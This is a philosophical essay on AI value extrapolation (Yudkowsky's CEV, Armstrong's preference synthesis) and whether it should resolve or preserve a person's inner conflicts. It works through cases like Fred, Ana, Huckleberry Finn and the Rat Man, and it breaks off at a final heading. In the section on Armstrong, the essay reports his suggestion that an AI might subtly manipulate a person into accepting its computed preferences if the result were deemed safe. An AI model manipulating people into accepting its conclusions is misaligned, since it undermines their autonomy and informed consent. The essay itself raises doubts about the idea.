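# Should value extrapolation resolve or preserve a person's inner conflicts?

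## What extrapolation asks of a person who is divided

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the person they wish to be. Some proposals would have advanced AI act on this volition instead of people's stated requests, since requests often rest on mistakes. The best known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI predict the extrapolated volitions of humankind and act on what they agree on.

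People disagree with one another, but a single person can also want incompatible things, and may go on wanting them however long they reflect. An AI serving that person could settle the conflict or preserve it. It could act only where their desires don't conflict, compromise between the conflicting desires, or let the person as they are today decide. Which is right depends a good deal on what the conflict consists of and exactly what "reflection" means.

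### Fred, and the clauses of the formula

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B. He describes what has gone wrong in several ways. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A and wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that this was A. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

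All these descriptions lead to box B in the diamond example, but they can give different answers for a divided person. Someone torn between two lives may later regret whichever one they choose, and there may be no missing fact that would have changed the choice.

The CEV formula has eight clauses. Under *knew more*, the AI corrects false beliefs, as in the diamond example. *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you would find, and prefer, a way that uses only three ropes and a teddy bear.

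The clause *were more the people we wished we were* matters most here, because under it the AI sides with one part of a person against another. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is acting out of hatred and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and with less hatred, Fred would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

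That seems right, but the verdict depends heavily on Fred's own view of his hatred. The AI asks what he would want with less hatred, not what he would want with fewer scruples, though a Fred with fewer scruples might repudiate them just as firmly. Only the first question is justified, because Fred wishes to lose the hatred but not the scruples. If someone wished to lose both, the AI could not use those wishes to choose between the questions.

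The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the extrapolation includes other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what you would become alone in a padded cell, so the AI also has to predict how people would influence one another, perhaps leaving out influences they would judge not worth having. Even for a single person, the idealization (the whole procedure that turns an actual person into the better-informed one whose wishes count) includes the company they keep while reflecting.

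Two further clauses limit where the AI acts. It should act where the extrapolation *converges rather than diverges*, and leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It should also act where wishes *cohere rather than interfere*. Coherence depends on how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. As a side effect, people at odds with themselves would count for less in the total than single-minded people. Yudkowsky withdrew these weighting rules from the core of the scheme before he finished the document, but kept them as something a later arrangement might adopt. He wrote them for populations and left open how to weigh the sides of one person.

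The formula ends with *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* and *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI works out which of his desires he would want it to count. It may also rewrite or replace its own procedure if people would want that. Again, this works smoothly for a person who has one answer about which desires should count.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the scheme, comes close to acknowledging the gap. It lists three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It notes in parentheses that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others, but does not answer it there.

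### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also proposed some measures, ad hoc by his own description, of how an extrapolation can go wrong or go too far.

*Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. If there is a 30% chance that you will want one, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute, there is some. The wish to be a better person can reduce spread or increase it. You may be unsure now whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, even though a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. But if you are unsure what kind of person to become, that one doubt may make millions of your other decisions less predictable.

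*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. An AI could predict both reactions with complete confidence and still have no way to please you. So muddle differs from uncertainty in that better prediction doesn't remove it.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to your present self. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, you would find your own volition incomprehensible. Fred's refusal to kill Steve is a medium-distance volition.

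When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent, and he considers it a serious error to force an answer out of an inadequate procedure.

### The philosophers' version

The idea that a person's good is what a better-informed self would want is much older than CEV. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considered the view that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. The word "now" matters because some ways of living change what people want, and a man might die satisfied with "the life of a contented pig" when he could have had something better.

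Sidgwick describes this process in mechanical terms, as a "composition of impulsive forces" that yields a "resultant desire". Forces acting on a body always have a resultant, even if it is zero, but a divided person's desires may not. He accepts the definition as intelligible, but thinks it closer to common sense to give the calm desire for one's own good authority over conflicting desires. That is already a way of resolving inner conflict, and it assumes that the calm desire is itself undivided.

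Twentieth-century philosophers developed the idea into what Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls the full information account. On this account, the preferences a person would have if they were fully informed about their options and what living them would be like (or some of those preferences) determine what is good for that person. Sobel counts Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among its defenders. In Railton's version, a person's good is what their informed self would want their uninformed self to want. The account has many critics, including, recently, Zhuang (2025) in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

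Personal CEV, which is CEV applied to one person, looks very similar to ideal advisor theories but has a different purpose. The forum writer crazy88 and a co-author drew this distinction in the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The philosophers mostly wanted to define a person's good, and a definition has to give an answer in every case. Personal CEV is a technique for finding out what someone values, well enough to act on, so it can return "unclear" without being refuted. That gives an AI designer some leeway when the person is divided, though the AI must still do something, even if it only waits.

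### Where inner conflicts come from

Suppose Ana has ageing parents and the offer of a research post abroad. She can stay near her parents, take the post, split her time between the two, or do neither. Her Care part is the cluster of desires and commitments that draws her home, and her Work part is the cluster that draws her abroad. A part here means a lasting cluster within one person that can oppose another such cluster, and it need not be a separate agent.

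Her conflict could have several sources. Yudkowsky lists possible sources of disagreement between people: wrong guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, and decisions we would not want the extrapolation to include. With some changes, the list can also apply to conflicts within one person.

Ana may wrongly believe that her father's illness will soon get worse, when it is stable. Once she learns this, she takes the post and is at peace with it. Yudkowsky, commenting under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, describes how an AI might deal with such cases. In his example, someone is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. The AI separates the person's final values from their beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own better ones, and reruns the decision. Yudkowsky adds that real human decision-making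 is messy, and that extracting a consistent set of values from it takes more than supplying unlimited knowledge.

Or she may have chosen a poor means to her end. Ana wants her parents to be safe and assumes she has to live near them to ensure it. With more thought, she would see that a good carer and a reliable neighbour would keep them safer than she could. As with the banana and the teddy bear, the *thought faster* condition corrects the mistake.

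Conflicts between final values are harder to resolve. A final value is something a person values for its own sake, not as a means to anything else. Suppose Ana wants to look after her parents *herself*, because they are her parents, and wants to do this research because she thinks it worth doing. A carer could no longer take her place. More information might even sharpen the conflict by making her more aware of what she would miss with either choice.

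Her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences) may also conflict. Ana sometimes thinks her ambition is selfish and wishes she had less of it. At other times she thinks guilt is a poor guide to life and wishes it influenced her less. The AI would shrink Work by granting the first wish and Care by granting the second. Yudkowsky's two entries about impulses we would outgrow and decisions we would not want included work well for Fred, who has decided which side of himself should go, but Ana hasn't made that decision.

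People find it hard to tell these sources of conflict apart in themselves. Ana may sincerely say that two of her final values conflict when her only problem is a mistaken belief about what her parents need. So an AI has reason to correct beliefs and improve plans before it concludes that anything deeper is wrong. People disagree about how much conflict would remain after that.

### Two ways of failing to converge

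Some conflict may remain after extrapolation. The AI might extrapolate Ana as far as it reasonably can and find her at a torn endpoint, still wanting both lives though she knows everything relevant about each. Or it might find multiple endpoints when it runs the extrapolation several times with different books, friends and orders of argument. Every run then produces a settled Ana, but she is a devoted daughter in some runs and a devoted scientist in others.

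Arbital gives an example in which extrapolation can reach multiple endpoints. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning about circular preferences. But the answer may vary wildly with how one explains them, so that each explanation leaves the person with a different settled request. In that case, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose their own toppings.

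Multiple endpoints are one form of spread. A torn endpoint is closer to muddle, though the match is loose, because it isn't contradictory to want two things that are too far apart to have together. A single run of the extrapolation is enough to show a torn endpoint. If there are multiple endpoints, however, an AI that ran it only once would find a contented Ana and might take her for the only answer.

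A rule that suits one of these outcomes may be wrong for the other. Leaving options open makes sense with multiple endpoints, because Ana's own life may well take her to one of them, and she can then choose. At a torn endpoint, she has already finished reflecting and still has no decision, so waiting only means that her parents get older and somebody else takes the post. A torn Ana might be glad to compromise by splitting her time, since she cares about both things, but each of the settled Anas might think that a waste.

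Picking one side of Ana's conflict also raises a different concern in each case. With multiple endpoints, Ana will endorse whichever settled view she ends up with, so the concern is who or what chose it. At a torn endpoint, picking one side overrides something she still values after all the reflection anyone could ask of her.

In a remark quoted on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, Yudkowsky applies his scheme to a single extrapolated human. He says the word "coherent" doesn't guarantee that a person's volition will be coherent. The AI should act only on the parts that are, he says, and where there are "multiple attractors" it should keep acceptable paths open and not try to decide between them. This guidance is clear for multiple endpoints but much less clear for a torn endpoint, where the extrapolation has reached a single outcome that still contains the conflict.

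### Putting numbers on Ana

Some of the proposed answers need more than a ranking of the options, so the scores below show how good each option is by the standard of each part of Ana, from 0 to 10.

| Option | Care | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near her parents | 10 | 0 |
| Take the post abroad | 0 | 10 |
| Split her time | 6 | 7 |
| Do neither | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are an illustration, and nobody knows how to measure such figures in a real person. Adding them up gives 10 for staying, 10 for going, 13 for splitting and 2 for neither, but this assumes that a point of Care is worth exactly a point of Work. If a point of Care is worth *k* points of Work instead, staying is worth 10*k*, going is worth 10, and splitting is worth 6*k* + 7. Splitting is then the best option only while *k* is between 0.5 and 1.75. Ana should stay if *k* is higher than that and go if it is lower.

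Nothing in the table determines *k*, and philosophers dispute whether anything could. crazy88 and the co-author raise the problem for versions of one person at different times, and treat it as the familiar difficulty of comparing different people's well-being, applied within one person. A commenter on their post asked why a vote should settle the matter within a person when nobody accepts voting as the final solution between people. Whatever the value of *k*, both parts prefer splitting her time to doing neither, which is the only pair of options on which they agree.

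## The case for resolving the conflict

If an AI knew the right value of *k* for Ana, it could add up her two columns and act on the highest total, and both sides of her would still count towards the answer. Resolving a conflict can also mean removing one side of it. Yudkowsky does this with Fred, whose hatred of Steve gets no weight.

### Why Fred's hatred gets no weight

Yudkowsky starts with an easier version of the case, in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Murdering Steve on Fred's behalf wouldn't count as helping Fred. Yudkowsky would refuse anyway on ethical grounds, but he sets these aside to ask only what would help. In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill, so the AI has to overrule a decision as well as an urge.

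Fred's hope of hating nobody takes the form of a wish to become one of the celestial beings of pure energy that his people believe in. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would keep deepening even after he learned that these beings are a myth, so it doesn't depend on his false belief in them. His decision to kill is much less robust, because it would fade along with his hatred.

Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely modify themselves, we would see Fred's regret over his hatred, once he had shed it, as similar to his regret over picking the wrong box. The hatred would then seem like another mistake for the AI to correct.

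In Fred's case, though, the AI only has to refrain from helping with a murder. Yudkowsky would let a person's extrapolated self veto things fairly easily, but he requires much more predictability and agreement before the AI steers towards something specific. Settling Ana's conflict would mean steering her towards one particular life, so Fred's case supports resolving the conflict less than it might seem to.

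### One person, one utility function

Yudkowsky also has a reason to want a coherent answer that applies even to people with no murderous impulses. In his comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he says that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, a single scale for scoring outcomes that accounts for all its preferences. Circular preferences don't fit on any such scale, and an agent that has them might pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales disputes how much this argument proves.

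People's preferences are incoherent partly because they judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation. Yudkowsky writes that a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and that experimenters can use this to produce circular preferences. Suppose Ana counts losses double, and a point of Care is worth a point of Work. While she lives near her parents, taking the post looks like a loss of 20 against a gain of 10, so she stays. If she had already moved abroad, going home would look just as bad, so she would stay abroad.

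Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation has to convert these judgments into judgments of the outcomes themselves. For Ana, this removes an inconsistency without favoring either option, since staying and going tie at 10 each.

So coherence in this sense doesn't require one side to win. A utility function can give weight to both Ana's parents and her research, but it has to specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. Some researchers doubt that a person needs a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means maximizing their satisfaction. If they are right, Ana might not have a utility function even if she felt no inner conflict.

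Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most people, including most dictators, would want a flourishing world if they had enough wisdom and no need to cling to power. A commenter objected to using "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition) for one person, arguing that "coherent" refers to combining many people's volitions. On this commenter's view, an individual needs no separate step to become coherent, because extrapolation already involves showing the person their inconsistencies and asking how they would like to settle them.

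The commenter imagines someone who values the feeling of heat in their mouth without knowing that it can come from temperature or from spice. On learning this, they could value either one, both or neither. They might ask which they would have valued if they had known from the start, or run several extrapolations and give each a percentage. The commenter thinks the choice belongs to that person, not to the AI's designers.

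The commenter's terminology doesn't quite match Yudkowsky's, since he also applies the word to a single extrapolated human, but the main point doesn't depend on the word. That point works well for the heat example, where someone discovers an ambiguity and probably doesn't much mind how it is resolved. Ana, however, has known about her conflict for years, and if the AI asks how she wants to settle it, she may give one answer when she feels guilty and another when she feels ambitious. The commenter argues well that Ana should be the one to settle it, but she may never do so.

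### Frankfurt on being wholehearted

Another reason to resolve the conflict could be that being undivided is good for Ana herself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, known for his work on desires about desires, argued for this in two papers and called the undivided condition wholeheartedness.

Frankfurt's *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) addresses a puzzle about meta-preferences. If Fred hates Steve but wishes he didn't, that wish is one more desire, and it's unclear why it should have any authority over the hatred. Appealing to a wish about the wish only raises the same question again. Frankfurt compares this to checking a sum. You could recheck it forever, but once you are confident that more checking would give the same answer, it isn't arbitrary to stop. Likewise, a person can commit decisively to a desire, with no conflict left unresolved and no expectation that further reflection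 would change their mind.

Frankfurt then distinguishes ranking competing desires from excluding one of them altogether. Someone who wants to see a film and also to go to a concert can rank the two, and if the film is sold out, they'll go to the concert. But someone who wants to congratulate an acquaintance may also notice a spiteful desire to injure him. If they can't find a chance to congratulate him, they don't injure him as their second choice, because they have given that desire no place in the ranking. Frankfurt calls such a desire an "outlaw".

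Fred's hatred is an outlaw in this sense. Ana would gladly stay near her parents if the post fell through, so her conflict looks more like the one between the film and the concert, though with far more at stake. An AI that treated her ambition the way Yudkowsky treats Fred's hatred would outlaw a desire she has never disowned.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt argues that ambivalence is a disease of the will. Just as someone who both accepts and denies a claim is sure to be wrong about something, someone whose will moves them in opposite directions is sure to get in their own way. A wholehearted person is satisfied with what moves them, meaning they have no restless urge to change it. Frankfurt thinks we want to be wholehearted for its own sake, and that an undivided will is a kind of freedom.

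The comparison with contradiction is the weakest step, because two desires that Ana can't satisfy together may both be worth having, whereas two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. She can take the post and do it well while missing her parents. David Velleman goes further and objects that Frankfurt's ideal resembles repression more than health.

Ana's conflict between Care and Work may not count as ambivalence. Frankfurt restricts the term to attitudes that are inherently opposed and both fully the person's own, which excludes desires that clash only because of circumstances. Care and Work clash because the research post is far from her parents. If a similar post opened near them, the conflict would disappear without any change in her. Her attitude to her ambition does qualify, because she sometimes wants to be moved by it and sometimes doesn't.

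Frankfurt's view therefore supports extrapolation less than it first seems to. If he is right, Ana has a reason to become wholehearted, and an AI might help by finding her a post nearer home. But an AI that calculates what a wholehearted Ana would want, and then acts on it, leaves the actual Ana as divided as before. Frankfurt also denies that people can make themselves wholehearted just by deciding to be.

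### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in unusual detail how an AI might turn one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. He published the method as a research agenda and explained it in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

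The AI first looks for what Armstrong calls partial preferences. For example, someone imagines going to the cinema with a friend, imagines going without the friend, and judges the first to be better. The judgment covers only a tiny part of the world. Armstrong looks for these judgments inside people's mental models because he and a co-author had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants unless we assume something about how rational they are. If a man loses at chess every evening, his losses don't show whether he is trying to win and playing badly or is a good player who wants to lose.

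Most people have never considered most situations, so the AI asks hypothetical questions to learn what they would prefer. Armstrong keeps these questions short, because a long series of leading questions can create new preferences. The AI then generalizes from the answers, so that a preference for seeing a particular film with a particular friend becomes part of a broader liking for films and for company.

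The AI then puts the person's preferences on a common scale. Armstrong's current choice is to score the best possible outcome for each preference as 1 and the average outcome as 0. The AI multiplies each rescaled preference by how strongly the person feels it, then adds up the preferences about the world. Armstrong considers preferences about the person's own identity more fragile, so the AI combines those using a softened version of taking the lowest score, which keeps any of them from losing too badly.

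Here are Ana's scores after rescaling, treating her four options as the only outcomes and giving both parts equal strength.

| Option | Care | Work | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near her parents | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.18 | −0.82 |
| Take the post abroad | −0.74 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Split her time | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Do neither | −0.57 | −0.64 | −1.20 | −0.64 |

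Splitting her time scores highest under both rules. The strict minimum also ranks doing neither above both full-time choices, which is absurd and a good reason to soften it. The rescaling also gives the missing exchange rate, making a point of Care worth about 0.96 points of Work.

But that rate depends on what else is on the list. Suppose Ana hears of three more posts abroad, each scoring 0 for Care and 9 for Work. She would never choose any of them over the first post, yet they raise the average for Work and lower it for Care, so a point of Care is now worth only 0.47 points of Work. Taking the first post now has the highest sum. Armstrong's average is meant to cover far more than a few job offers, so a real calculation would be more stable, but it would still depend on which outcomes the AI includes and how it counts them. Armstrong says he has found no way of rescaling that has all the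 formal properties one would want.

He also responds to such worries by arguing that modest changes in the weights may change the outcome a lot without making it much worse. He compares someone split 50/50 between two versions of utilitarianism with someone split 45/55. A powerful AI might build very different futures for them, but if one future is fine by the person's present standards, the other should be too. This may hold for Ana if she could be happy with either life. But if she would still grieve the loss of one after all her reflection, a small change in the weights matters a good deal.

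In *Toy model piece #5*, a follow-up post, Armstrong reports that his earlier method of adding up preferences fails for a more basic reason. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, and each comparison gives the winner 1, the loser −1 and everything else 0. The totals are −1 for A, 0 for B and C, and 1 for D, so the preference for C over B is lost. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the case of a robot with mixed preferences about sorting objects, using an energy-minimizing formula that finds the function that fits all the comparisons with the least total error.

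### How meta-preferences enter, and how far they go

A person's meta-preferences can override Armstrong's defaults if they are strong enough. For example, the wish to be thin doesn't outrank the wish for a slice of cake by default, but many people want their long-term wishes to have priority, and this gives the wish to be thin more weight. The AI combines the highest-level preferences first, uses the result to adjust the weights of those below, and continues down until it reaches ordinary preferences about the world.

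Unlike the proposal to ask people how to settle their own inconsistencies, this method produces an answer even when a person's meta-preferences conflict. The AI gives a weight to Ana's wish for less ambition and another to her wish for less guilt, then combines them as it would any other preferences. But when a person is divided about herself, the result depends more on the designer's defaults. Armstrong acknowledges that these defaults reflect his own assumptions, including his rejection of moral realism and his worry about oversimplifying.

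Under Armstrong's approach, unlike Yudkowsky's, Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred would reduce the hatred's weight, perhaps to almost nothing, but wouldn't automatically abolish it. Armstrong thinks human preferences are rarely complete opposites, so some compromise is usually available. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. A similar compromise would keep Steve safe and give Fred another outlet for his hatred.

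*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) doubts that people's meta-preferences deserve this much influence. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and these mistakes can do more damage with each extra layer of meta-preferences. If the objection is right, it also applies to Yudkowsky, since his last two clauses let people's wishes about extrapolation govern the extrapolation.

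### Guarding against a person who is too simple

Armstrong wants a single utility function because he thinks that without one, people's values drift. If you have circular preferences among desserts, the order in which someone offers them decides what you eat, and similar accidents could decide your deeper values. He expects people to move towards utility functions anyway as they gain more control over their own minds, so he wants to settle on one early, while it still resembles the person.

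But Armstrong distrusts the usual way of reaching coherence. In reflective equilibrium, a person revises their preferences and meta-preferences until they all fit together. Very simple preferences fit together most easily, because someone who cares about almost nothing has little to reconcile. The person also judges consistency by the values they hold at the time, so they could end up with values very far from their original ones and still count as consistent. If many different people would end up with the same simple values, Armstrong takes this as a sign that the process has discarded most of what they started with.

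Armstrong illustrates the danger with a series of idealized versions of himself, each wanting to be more compassionate than the last. Eventually one values insects as much as humans. The next values rocks as much as humans, and gets rid of the humans because they damage mountains. Every step follows from a wish to be a better person, much like Fred's wish to hate nobody, but the Armstrong who took the first step would be appalled by the last.

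Several features of the method are meant to prevent this. The AI stays close to the person's starting preferences, though these can be overridden, since some rest on false beliefs. It puts little emphasis on making the result simple. It also gives less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations, where concepts that normally go together may no longer do so. Armstrong's example is a people bred to want slavery but not enjoy it. Our usual objections to slavery support different conclusions in their case. He thinks gaps like this are harder to handle than contradictions. His later work, discussed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is about extending concepts sensibly to new situations.

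Two problems remain that Armstrong doesn't claim to have solved. People want to go on growing morally, and a fixed utility function leaves limited room for that. They also tend to reject any account of their "true" preferences simply because it comes from a machine. Armstrong suggests involving the person in building the utility function, and also that the AI might subtly manipulate the person into accepting the result if it were known to be safe. Manipulation would end the disagreement between Ana and the AI, but it is the kind of influence he carefully kept out of the initial questions.

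### Huckleberry Finn

Everything so far assumes that the self a person wishes to be is better than the self they are. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) is the standard counterexample. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to give Jim up. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board.

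Huck thinks he failed to live up to his principles because he was weak, or "warn't man enough", not because the principles were wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), which compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler. In Bennett's account, Himmler also felt some sympathy for his victims, and took pride in overcoming it for the sake of his principles. Bennett concludes that people should sometimes test their principles against their sympathies. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) and argues that Huck responds to Jim as a person, despite his beliefs about property, and so acts for good moral reasons without recognizing them as such.

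Applying *were more the people we wished we were* to Huck gives a bad result. Like Fred, Huck has a principle, a feeling that works against it, and a wish to be rid of the feeling. An AI that grants this wish produces a tougher Huck who hands Jim over and is ashamed of ever having hesitated. The procedure that saved Steve sends Jim back to slavery, because it removes the feeling that was the best thing about Huck.

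Armstrong's weights give Huck's sympathy for Jim some protection, because a weak meta-preference need not override a strong feeling. Armstrong mentions empathy for an enemy as one such feeling. Huck's loyalty to Jim is strong, and his wish to be tougher may not be. But the protection depends on how strongly Huck feels each of them. A boy with the same sympathy and a stronger conscience would still lose the sympathy.

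The usual reply is that the AI would correct Huck's beliefs too. Huck thinks that God will send him to hell for helping Jim, and he's surprised to discover that Jim loves his family as much as white people love theirs. If his beliefs were corrected and he heard the arguments against slavery, he would probably give up the principle, and then he would have no reason to wish his sympathy away.

This is plausible for Huck, who picked up his principle from the people around him and never examined it. But it assumes that the principle rests on beliefs that more knowledge would correct, and some principles may not rest on such beliefs. The comments under Habryka's post include an argument about religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka thinks hardly anyone would still believe in hell if they knew everything. The other commenter answers that the wish for hell may have become a final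 value, a picture of a just world, which could outlast belief in God. A Huck who valued slavery in this way could learn every fact about Jim and still want to be tougher.

The reply also depends on Huck still having his sympathy when he learns the facts. Learning how much Jim misses his children changes Huck's mind partly because he cares about Jim, and a Huck who had already toughened himself might learn the same thing and feel nothing. The result is therefore path dependent, because it varies with the order of the steps. A designer could have the AI correct beliefs first and remove feelings only afterwards, if the better-informed person still wanted them gone. Fred would still lose his hatred under this rule, since he would still want to be rid of it after he stopped believing his myths.

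The rule wouldn't help someone whose cruel principle contains no factual mistake. A designer could protect that person's sympathy by telling the AI that sympathy is better than cruelty. It probably is, but the AI would then be acting on the designer's values, because the person would have chosen the cruelty.

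## The case for preserving the conflict

An AI that removed Huck's sympathy for Jim would make him a worse person, and it might also misjudge what he wants. Extrapolation is supposed to find out what a particular person wants. If Ana would still want both lives after learning every relevant fact, an answer that includes only one of them doesn't match what she wants.

The idealized Ana will differ from the actual one even if her conflict is preserved, because she knows more. So anyone who wants to preserve the conflict has to explain why losing it is worse than losing a false belief.

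### What a choice leaves behind

"Ethical Consistency" (1965), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, compares conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Suppose you believe that today is Sunday and that the library is open, and then learn that the library never opens on Sundays. You have to give up at least one belief, and once you know which was false, you have no reason to miss it. But if you want to spend the weekend at the sea and also want to finish a book, and you choose the book, you may still wish you had seen the sea. Williams thinks moral conflicts are more like the second case. You can be sure you chose rightly and still feel the claim you didn't meet, which philosophers call a moral remainder.

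Williams's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must either sacrifice his daughter to a goddess or give up the expedition he leads against Troy. Williams thinks that even if Agamemnon acted for the best, he might lie awake afterwards, and that he wouldn't be confused to do so.

*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) sets out the logic of Agamemnon's conflict. He ought to further the expedition, and he ought to spare his daughter. If two obligations always combine into one, he ought to do both. But he can't do both, and if people ought to do only what they can, it's not the case that he ought to do both. Williams avoids this contradiction by rejecting the rule that combines obligations. He says people in Agamemnon's position think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both.

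Beirlaen replies that we sometimes need that rule. Suppose Smith's country requires him to fight or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to do alternative service, but we can reach that conclusion only by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore keeps the rule for cases where a person can meet both.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's wants. She wants to look after her parents herself and she wants the research post, but she needn't want the impossible combination of the two. Her wants are consistent as they stand, so the AI has no contradiction to remove. It also has a practical reason to keep both on record. If a similar post opened near her parents, she could have everything she wanted, but an AI that had discarded one of her wants would have no reason to look for such a post.

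In *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, Kahn (2011) distinguishes outweighing a claim from cancelling it. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and she calls it off, your obligation is gone. If you miss the lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital, you do the right thing but still owe your friend an explanation. Kahn argues that regret can be the appropriate response to a moral conflict.

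Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. If Ana had more reason to go than to stay, it is unclear what she should regret. One answer is that her reason to stay came from people she still loves. If she moved abroad and felt nothing on hearing that her mother had spent her birthday alone, we would wonder how much she had ever cared. This explains why she probably will feel regret, though perhaps not why she ought to. That may be enough for extrapolation, because the AI only needs to know what she values.

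Even so, Williams doesn't show that the AI should leave Ana undecided. She could take the post without hesitation and still be sad about her parents. Armstrong's method of adding up weighted preferences could allow for this too, since it would still give weight to Care after she moved and might recommend frequent visits. Williams's argument counts against deleting the side that loses, but not against outweighing it.

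### The Rat Man's wish to be whole

David Velleman is suspicious of the wish to be undivided. Frankfurt came to believe that what people care about gives each of them an essential nature. In *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman denies that we have such natures, though he agrees that we sometimes seem to. In his essay "Identification and Identity", first published in 2001, he looks for the source of this illusion and draws on the case of one of Sigmund Freud's patients.

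Freud described the patient, known as the Rat Man, in 1909. He was a young lawyer with an obsessive fear that his father and the woman he loved would suffer a torture involving rats, although his father had died years before. One day he moved a stone out of the road because her carriage might hit it. Then he decided this was absurd, and felt compelled to return and put it back. Freud saw love in the first act and hostility in the second. He thought the man had both loved and hated his father since childhood, and had repressed the hatred.

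Velleman objects that the Rat Man had already tried what Frankfurt recommends. He had sided with his love and disowned his hatred, and on Velleman's reading, disowning it made him ill. Velleman takes his wish to be whole to have been a defence against his own feelings. The hatred continued to affect him in ways he couldn't understand. If he had accepted it as his own, his love and anger might have tempered each other, as they do in most families.

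Velleman's objection raises a problem for the clause *were more the people we wished we were*. The Rat Man sincerely wished not to hate his father, much as Fred wishes to hate nobody. But an AI that works out what the Rat Man would want without the hatred leaves it out of its model rather than repressing it, so the modelled man has no urge to move stones about. The part of the objection that concerns illness therefore doesn't apply to extrapolation.

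One reason to preserve an inner conflict is that the person's wish to end it may not survive greater self-knowledge. Freud's patient the Rat Man wanted to be free of hatred partly because he couldn't bear to know that he felt it, and he might have dropped the wish once he could bear to know it. So an AI should give a person more self-knowledge before asking which feelings they want to lose, just as it should correct Huck Finn's beliefs about slavery before it considers removing his sympathy for Jim.

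It is hard to say how far this applies beyond the Rat Man. He is one patient, described by Freud, whose own theory the case illustrates. The case shows at most that some wishes for unity are defences. Ana may want to be undivided for a different reason, such as being tired of lying awake.

Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that ordinary life also involves ambivalence, since one important kind of forgiveness, of oneself as well as of others, includes an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with wholeheartedness. Suppose Ana goes abroad and later forgives herself for leaving. If she no longer thought she had let her parents down, she would have nothing to forgive. So she has to keep believing that she wronged them while giving up some of her anger at herself.

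### Is it a fault to be divided?

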